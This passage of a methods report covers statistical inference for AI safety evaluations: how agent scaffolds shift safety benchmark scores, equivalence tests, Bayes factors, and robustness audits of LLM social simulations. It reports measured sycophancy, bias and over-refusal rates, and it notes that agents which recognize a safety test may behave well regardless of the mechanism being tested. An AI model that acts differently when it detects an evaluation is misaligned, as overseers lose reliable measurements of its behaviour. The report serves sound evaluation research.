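*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used equivalence tests on a much larger scale. A scaffold is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent, for example by letting it use tools or dividing its work into steps. Developers usually test a model's safety without one. Gringras asked whether those safety results still hold when the same model answers the same questions through a scaffold.

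The study compared asking the model directly with using three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, and the first copy can then revise it. Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate worker and combines their answers.

Six models answered questions from four benchmarks:

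- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias.
- TruthfulQA (817) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 combined) test whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.
- A sycophancy test (500) measures whether models agree with the user's stated opinions.

After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. Gringras had registered a margin of ±2 percentage points as the smallest difference that might affect a decision to deploy a model.

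Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The 90% intervals for the change from asking directly were −1.19 to −0.30 percentage points for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent scaffold. Both intervals exclude zero but lie inside the equivalence margin, so the effects of these scaffolds were detectable but small enough to count as equivalent to asking directly. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra failure for every 14 questions.

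The conclusion that both small effects lay within the equivalence margin held up better than the conclusion that they differed from zero. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6, which had helped to build the test software, made both effects non-significant. A cruder calculation that ignored the use of the same questions in every condition also made them non-significant, but its 90% intervals still lay inside the margin.

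### What the averages hid

The picture changes when the benchmarks are separated. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 90% intervals:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7) | +2.1 (+0.9 to +3.3) | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (−0.1 to +1.3) | +4.1 (+3.2 to +5.1) | −19.3 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
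| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to +0.3) | +6.7 (+5.0 to +8.4) |

Only 4 of the 12 comparisons passed the equivalence test: ReAct on the first three benchmarks and the multi-agent scaffold on the last. Of the other eight, seven were clearly different from zero and one, map-reduce on sycophancy, was inconclusive.

The multi-agent scaffold's average of −0.8 therefore combines a large loss on BBQ with gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. It also depends on how many questions each benchmark has. Without TruthfulQA, the average would be about −3.2 (calculated here from the published effects), and the scaffold would no longer count as equivalent.

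Even within BBQ, the critic had opposite effects. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the accompanying passage answers, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A critic looking for bias may make models too reluctant to name anyone. In a separate experiment, strict instructions to check for bias raised the share of "unknown" answers to answerable questions from 9.4% to 31.6%.

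The models also moved in opposite directions. On sycophancy, map-reduce had almost no average effect:

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | With map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

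The changes for Opus and Llama differ by 35.6 points, yet the upper end of the pooled 90% interval was +2.07, only 0.07 points beyond the equivalence margin. With slightly more data, map-reduce might have passed the test for equivalence to direct questions on sycophancy, even though it changed sycophancy by more than 15 points in two of the five models.

Effects on individual questions can also cancel out. On a control set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

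### Why map-reduce scored lower

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually did not pass the answer options to the workers. In a sample of runs, the options appeared in half of the questions the scaffold received but in at most 4% of the sub-questions it sent out. Only the final step received the full question again.

Gringras tested this explanation by giving the options back to the workers on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama. Across the five models, it recovered about 60% (calculated here from the published counts). So dropping the options was probably the main cause, although the new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped on its own.

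The 7.3 points partly reflect a change in the test, so they don't necessarily mean that the models became less safe. In another experiment, asking questions without answer options changed average scores by about 5 to 20 points on three safety benchmarks, though the two formats also had different scoring methods.

### Testing for equivalence where the decision is made

A pooled equivalence test checks whether the average effect across models and benchmarks is small, but a developer choosing a scaffold for Opus needs the result for Opus. The team should therefore decide before the study which groups have to pass the test on their own.

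Claiming that a scaffold is harmless for every model requires every model's interval to lie inside the margin. This needs no correction for multiple tests, but it takes far more data. With 500 questions per condition and a 90% rate of safe answers, the 90% interval for one model on one benchmark extends about 3.1 points to each side, so it can't fit inside a margin of ±2 points. About 3,900 questions per condition would give 80% power. Both figures were calculated for this report and treat the conditions as independent. Using the same questions in both conditions would lower them.

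Conclusions about models outside the study are even harder to support. Gringras resampled the questions but kept the same six models, so the intervals don't include variation between models. Treating each model's overall change as one observation gives a 90% interval of −2.4 to +0.9 for ReAct and −3.2 to +1.6 for the multi-agent scaffold (calculated here). Neither interval fits inside the margin. The study therefore shows equivalence for both scaffolds on average across these six models, but doesn't establish it for other models.

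A team can also test directly whether the effects differ between groups. Gringras ran such a test and overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all models equally. If a test like this finds no difference, that is only weak evidence that the effects are equal, because interactions take many more runs to detect than main effects.

A small share of explained variance also doesn't show that an effect is absent. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst conditions differed by 47.5 points.

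### Specification curves for small effects

Gringras listed 29 choices that an analyst could reasonably make differently. The main specification curve varied three of them: which benchmarks to include, which models to include and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe. This gave 18 analyses.

| Scaffold | Analyses with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Map-reduce | 18 of 18 |
| Multi-agent | 15 of 18 |
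| ReAct | 12 of 18 |

Map-reduce lowered safety in every analysis. The odds of a safe answer were 0.51 to 0.73 times the odds with direct questions (median 0.62). ReAct's significant effects included some decreases and at least two increases. This mix is expected from the benchmark results, because ReAct's average loss comes almost entirely from XSTest and OR-Bench. Leaving them out changes its average effect from −0.8 to about +0.2 points (calculated here).

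A broader exploratory specification curve varied nine choices across five models, for 384 analyses. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of them and lowered the odds of a safe answer in 249, significantly in 233. The multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety in 74.2% of the analyses, although the main result was a small decrease. When an effect is close to zero, its direction can depend on the analyst's choices.

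A count of significant results can support a claim that an effect exists. To support a claim that an effect is negligible, it is more useful to count how many analyses give a 90% interval inside the margin. Twelve significant results out of 18 would still be consistent with a negligible effect for ReAct if all 18 intervals lay within ±2 points.

### Bayesian evidence for no effect

Bayesian methods can measure evidence in favour of no effect. A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Usually one hypothesis is that the effect is exactly zero, and the other is that it isn't, with a prior distribution over how large it might be. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of zero means the data were five times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second.

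A Bayes factor can favour zero effect even when the p-value is below 0.05. Patra and Jha's two reading-app trials both have p = 0.034. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the smaller trial gives a Bayes factor of 2.2 in favour of an effect, which is weak evidence. The larger trial gives 3.7 in favour of zero (calculated here from their formula), because its observed gain was only 0.03 and the prior under the alternative hypothesis put most of its probability on much larger effects.

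Patra and Jha distinguish evidence that an effect is exactly zero from evidence that it is too small to matter. For the second claim, a researcher can calculate the *posterior probability* (the probability after combining the prior with the data) that the effect lies inside the margin.

The common objection to both methods is that the analyst chooses the prior. The table shows how much that choice affects SWARM's audit comparison. The priors are normal distributions centred on zero, and all figures are calculated for this report with a normal approximation.

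| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor for exactly zero | Probability that the effect is within ±0.010, before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.2 | 95% | 98% |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 38% | 85% |
| 0.10 | 14 | 8% | 83% |

The objection is strong for the Bayes factor. An analyst who wants to show that audits do nothing could choose a very wide prior and report a factor of 14 from the same five seeds per setting. More runs wouldn't solve this, because even in a large study, doubling the width of the prior roughly doubles the Bayes factor in favour of zero effect.

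The posterior probability depends less on the prior. It is 85% with the middle prior and 83% with one five times as wide. The narrow prior gives 98%, but the probability was already 95% before the data, so the data added little. With enough runs, any prior that doesn't rule out the true effect leads to nearly the same posterior probability.

Supporters of Bayesian methods reply that a prior is at least visible, so readers who disagree with it can substitute their own. Analysts can also justify a prior with earlier results. In SWARM's other sweeps, changing a lever moved toxicity by up to about 0.04, so a prior standard deviation of 0.02 is reasonable but 0.10 is not. This reply is convincing if the report gives results for several priors, including one that a sceptic would accept. The equivalence test needs no prior, but its result depends just as much on the choice of margin.

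In a scripted simulator, where an effect can be exactly zero, the event logs can prove it, which no Bayes factor can do.

### Wording the result

For every outcome, a report should give the estimate, the interval, the margin, and who or what the average covers. The phrase "no significant effect" leaves all of these out. The sentences below use the results in this section. The audit sentence for an undecided result assumes the team had fixed a margin of 0.010 in advance.

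| Result | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Different | "Map-reduce lowered the rate of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), which is more than our registered margin of 2 points." |
| Different, but size unclear | "Raising the tax from 0 to 0.30 raised toxicity by 0.0195 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.032). The rise may be smaller or larger than 0.02, the smallest change that would matter." |
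| Equivalent | "ReAct changed the BBQ score by −0.2 points (90% interval −0.7 to +0.3), which is within our registered margin of 2 points." |
| Different and equivalent | "Averaged over six models and four benchmarks, ReAct lowered the rate of safe answers by 0.8 points (90% interval 0.3 to 1.2). This is within our margin of 2 points, but the rate fell by 5.2 points on XSTest and OR-Bench." |
| Undecided | "Raising the audit probability from 0 to 0.50 changed toxicity by +0.0013 (90% interval −0.012 to +0.015). We can't tell whether the change is within our margin of 0.010." |
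| Exclusion bound | "We set no margin in advance. The data rule out a change in toxicity of 0.015 or more in either direction." |
| Bayesian result | "The probability that audits change toxicity by less than 0.010 is 85%, and it ranges from 83% to 98% across the three priors we tried." |
| Zero by construction | "Charging agents for harm did not change toxicity, because agents in this simulator do not respond to costs." |

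## How far a result carries beyond the simulator

Even a carefully worded result describes only the simulator that produced it. Readers usually want to know whether the result holds more widely, such as in other scenarios, with other models or in a real marketplace, and a confidence interval from repeated runs doesn't account for that uncertainty.

### More seeds or more scenarios

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) write a simulation's outcome as Y(θ, ξ), where θ is the configuration, including the prompts, model and rules, and ξ is the random draws. Running more seeds averages over ξ but leaves θ unchanged, so it can't show whether another reasonable configuration would give a different answer.

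Suppose a mechanism's true effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of τ, and the difference between "on" and "off" for a single seed varies with a standard deviation of σ. If a team tests S scenarios with n seeds each, and the scenarios are a fair sample of those it cares about, the average effect has a variance of

τ²/S + σ²/(S × n)

More seeds shrink only the second term. The table uses τ = 0.02 and σ = 0.0165, the value for two unpaired runs of SWARM's strict-governance cell. All figures were calculated for this report.

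| Scenarios | Seeds per scenario | Pairs of runs | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.0151 | ±0.19 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0141 | ±0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.0082 | ±0.019 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.0048 | ±0.010 |

With 1,000 seeds per scenario, the team would know the average effect in its two scenarios almost exactly, but it would still have only two observations of how the effect varies between scenarios. With two observations, the multiplier from the t-distribution is 12.7, and the interval is several times wider than any effect in SWARM's sweeps. Ten scenarios with one seed each give far more information about scenarios in general and require only 10 pairs of runs instead of 2,000.

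New scenarios take work to build, so one seed each isn't always the best choice. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of seeds per scenario is

n = (σ/τ) × √(cost of a new scenario ÷ cost of a pair of runs)

If building a scenario costs as much as 25 pairs of runs, this gives about four seeds.

### One persona in two formats

Prompt wording is also part of the configuration, and it can matter more than the mechanism under study. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Both agents received the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize its long-term payoff. When the persona was written as a bulleted list instead of a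 short paragraph, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower, with 30 seeds per condition.

The October study repeated the comparison with paired seeds. Cooperation fell from 98.2% with the paragraph to 23.0% with the list, a difference of 75.2 points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). A team that used only the paragraph could have run thousands of seeds and reported, with a very narrow interval, that these agents almost always cooperate.

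The two texts differ slightly in content, since the paragraph mentions staying competitive in a closing clause while the list gives it its own line. The program also counts any answer it can't parse as a defection, so teams that reuse this design should check whether one format produces more of these. But few researchers would expect either detail to determine whether agents cooperate.

The October study also varied how the prompt described the game and how it displayed the earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

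| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Display of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Picking the largest difference exaggerates the small values, and neither of Gemini's lower figures is statistically significant. But the persona's format has a large effect in three models, and a team that tested only DeepSeek would have missed it.

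Testing a prompt on one agent at a time can also be misleading. Changing the prompt from a paragraph to a list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules, compared with 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Interaction between agents also increased the effect in Claude and Gemini but reduced it in DeepSeek.

A second simulation, in which 100 agents with fixed opinions discuss AI regulation on a social network, shows that a null result may not hold in later tests. In May, doubling the number of posts that GPT-5.2 agents saw significantly increased how much they interacted with like-minded agents, while the probability that an agent was active in a given round had no significant effect. Ye and colleagues warned in the May paper that "null tests do not establish robustness". In October, with the same model, the probability of being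 active had a significant effect and doubling the posts did not. Pairing the seeds may have helped to reveal the effect of activity. The correction for multiple tests could have made the effect of doubling the posts non-significant, but it can't explain why the estimate itself fell from 0.030 to 0.001.

### Matching the checks to the claim

The TRAILS framework (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations) lists what a team could vary in a simulation. It divides the design into three levels: the agents (their model, persona and memory), the interaction (who can act, when and how) and the system (the network, institutions and population). It treats changes in presentation, such as the format of a persona, separately because they should not affect the result.

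How much a team should check depends on what it wants to claim:

| Claim | Required evidence |
|---|---|
| Exploratory: this could happen | The result doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model |
| Mechanism: this is why it happens | It also survives changes to the agents, memory, interaction rules, environment and measures |
| Policy: this intervention works | The strongest checks, because readers may take the result as a forecast |

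Open-ended simulations and high-stakes subjects need more checks at every level. By this standard, "we found no effect, so developers can drop this safeguard" is a policy claim, even in an exploratory study. The rule is sensible but vague, since it sets no minimum number of prompts or models.

TRAILS also asks teams to state beforehand which changes ought to matter. In the social network, agents with more like-minded neighbours should interact more with people who agree with them, so if the conclusion changes with this setting, that limits where it applies. A conclusion that changes with the format of a persona depends on the implementation. To call a conclusion robust, a team needs to fix a tolerance in advance, just as an equivalence test needs a margin.

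One objection is that such audits cost too much. Ye and colleagues reply that teams can concentrate on the features most likely to affect their claim. Teams can also divide their planned runs among several prompts, which adds little cost.

### What happened under stricter conditions

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 simulations from 350 papers, after an earlier version had covered 42. All of them used language-model agents to study social behaviour. PIMMUR is an acronym for six criteria. The failure rates below are calculated from the published pass rates, which exclude studies with too little information to judge.

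| Criterion | Requirement | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds or traits | 14.6% |
| Interaction | Agents react to each other, not to statistics supplied by the researcher | 7.4% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 16.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't tell agents to show the behaviour under study | 53.3% |
| Unawareness | Fewer than half of six models can guess the purpose of the experiment | 62.3% |
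| Realism | Claims about people rest on data from people | 63.9% |

Overall, 91.1% of the studies failed at least one criterion, and only 14 clearly met all six. The true failure rates may be higher because many papers don't publish their prompts.

A model may recognize an experiment without behaving differently, so the audit also reran five published experiments under stricter conditions. In one, agents spread fake news after a prompt told them to show confirmation bias. Deleting that instruction lowered the share of agents that believed the news from 56% to 33%. This rerun is the most convincing of the five because only the instruction changed, and the gap persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts.

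The other reruns are harder to interpret. In one original experiment, three agents were told who was friends with whom, and they tended to form stable patterns of friendship and hostility. In the rerun, the agents had personalities and had to infer the relationships from conversation, and the share of stable patterns fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. The rerun also measured relationships differently, using software that rates the sentiment of a text, which may explain part of the drop. Messages passed along a chain of agents lost their meaning faster when the agents weren't told to be accurate, and agents followed the majority less often when they had to infer its opinion from a discussion. In the fifth experiment, on how social networks grow, the stricter version matched real data better than the original. Several of the reruns used old models, such as GPT-3.5, so the sizes of these changes may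 differ in current models.

Studies of safety mechanisms need to adapt these criteria. Telling some agents to cheat is acceptable if the question is how an audit handles cheats, but telling them to fear audits would predetermine the result. For claims about deployed AI agents, realism requires data from deployed agents. Unawareness of being tested may matter most for null results, because agents that recognize a safety test might behave well with or without the mechanism. As a first check, a team can show the model the prompts and ask it what the experiment is testing.

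### Spreading runs over prompts, models and scenarios

To support a general claim, a team should vary the features it wants to generalize over. It should first decide whether to treat each feature as fixed or sampled. If a company will deploy only two models, the model is a fixed factor with two levels, and the team should report a result for each. If ten prompt wordings stand for all the ways a developer might write the instructions, they are a sample, and the team should also estimate how much the effect varies between them.

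Sampling should follow a rule that can't favour a particular result. For example, several people could each write a version of the prompt before any runs, and a reader who doesn't know the hypothesis could check that the versions mean the same thing. The team could also draw the share of adversarial agents at random from a plausible range instead of always using one in five. Every wording, model and population mix should appear equally often with the mechanism on and off.

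In an invented example, a mechanism's effect varies with a standard deviation of 2 points between wordings, 3 between models and 4 between scenarios, and the difference from a single pair of runs varies by another 5. If these sources are independent and their contributions add up, the average effect has a standard error of

√(2²/wordings + 3²/models + 4²/scenarios + 5²/pairs)

| Wordings | Models | Scenarios | Pairs of runs | Standard error |
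|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 240 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 240 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 24 | 240 | 1.8 |

A team using the first design would probably report a standard error of 0.3, because its data contain only the variation between runs. The second design runs each combination once. The third has too few runs to cover every combination, so the team would spread the runs evenly, as in a fractional design. The formula leaves out interactions between the sources, such as a wording that matters only in some models, and these would make the true standard errors larger.

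Simulation studies rarely sample models or scenarios at random. Language models share much of their training data, and SWARM's seven scenarios are the ones its developers wrote. A mixed model can estimate the variation among these scenarios, but claiming that future scenarios will resemble them requires a separate argument.

The report should also give a *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect in one new scenario is likely to fall, because a developer with only one marketplace needs this more than the average. Suppose a mechanism lowers toxicity by an average of 0.02 in seven scenarios, with τ = 0.02 and a standard error of 0.0078. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −0.039 to −0.001, so the mechanism helps on average. But the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.073 to +0.033. Even if the estimates of the average and τ were exact, the mechanism would raise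 toxicity in about 16% of scenarios. All these intervals and percentages were calculated here, assuming effects are normally distributed.

### Comparing a simulation with real data

Testing whether simulated results match reality requires outside data, because varying the configuration shows only whether the results agree with each other. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* compared 30 simulated months of a technology forum with 30 real months from Voat, and counted a measure as matching if the two 99% confidence intervals overlapped.

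| Measure | Simulation | Voat | Intervals overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 593 | 569 | Yes |
| Users | 610 | 591 | Yes |
| Daily active users | 37.3 | 32.7 | Yes |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | No |
| Average toxicity | 0.143 | 0.119 | No |
| Share of connected users in the network's core | 19.6% | 5.1% | No |

The three matches are weak evidence. The researchers had set the simulation's growth and activity rates using samples from the same forum, so some agreement on the numbers of users and threads was expected. The comparison also had 80% power to detect only differences of at least 0.91 standard deviations, or about 96 threads (17%) and 6 daily users (20%). Mean daily users differed by 4.6, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 8.3, so an ordinary test at the 0.05 level would have found a mismatch (all calculated here from the published means and standard deviations). The researchers describe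 the overlaps as coarse agreement, not equivalence.

The simulated months also varied too little. The number of threads had a standard deviation of 32 across simulated runs and 146 across real months. An interval based only on simulated runs would therefore greatly understate how much a real forum varies.

The mismatches are more useful because they show which interventions the simulation would misjudge. Simulated opening posts were 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were slightly less toxic than real ones. A filter on opening posts would therefore probably look more valuable in the simulation than it would be on Voat. In shorter test runs, giving the agents neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47%, so the level of toxicity depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the personas.

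Matching a forum's normal state also doesn't show that a simulation responds correctly to a new rule. A stronger test would simulate a rule that a real platform once introduced and compare the resulting change with the change on the platform. Even if the two matched, the result would apply only to similar settings. According to the study, its agents, which have no memory of their own, will probably do worse at imitating larger forums, and each new community needs its own comparison.

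### The case for simple simulators

Many simple simulators would fail these tests, but their defenders can reply that the tests are irrelevant. A scripted economy like SWARM is used to work out what follows from stated assumptions, not to forecast, and leaving out realistic detail makes it easier to see why something happens. *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts this use and applies its criteria only when researchers make claims about real human societies.

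This defence is sound, but it limits what a null result can support. SWARM's harm-internalization sweep refutes the claim that charges for harm work whatever the agents do, and it suggests studying the agents' response next. It doesn't show that charges would fail in a real market, where agents can respond to them. A null result from a few noisy runs supports even less if its interval still includes effects large enough to matter.

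Positive results have the same limits. SWARM's circuit-breaker sweep suggests that a moderate threshold can work better than a strict or lenient one, an idea worth testing elsewhere. The best value in the sweep, 0.35, depends on SWARM's payoffs, scripts and mix of agents, so a developer who copied it into a real marketplace would be treating the simulator as a forecast.
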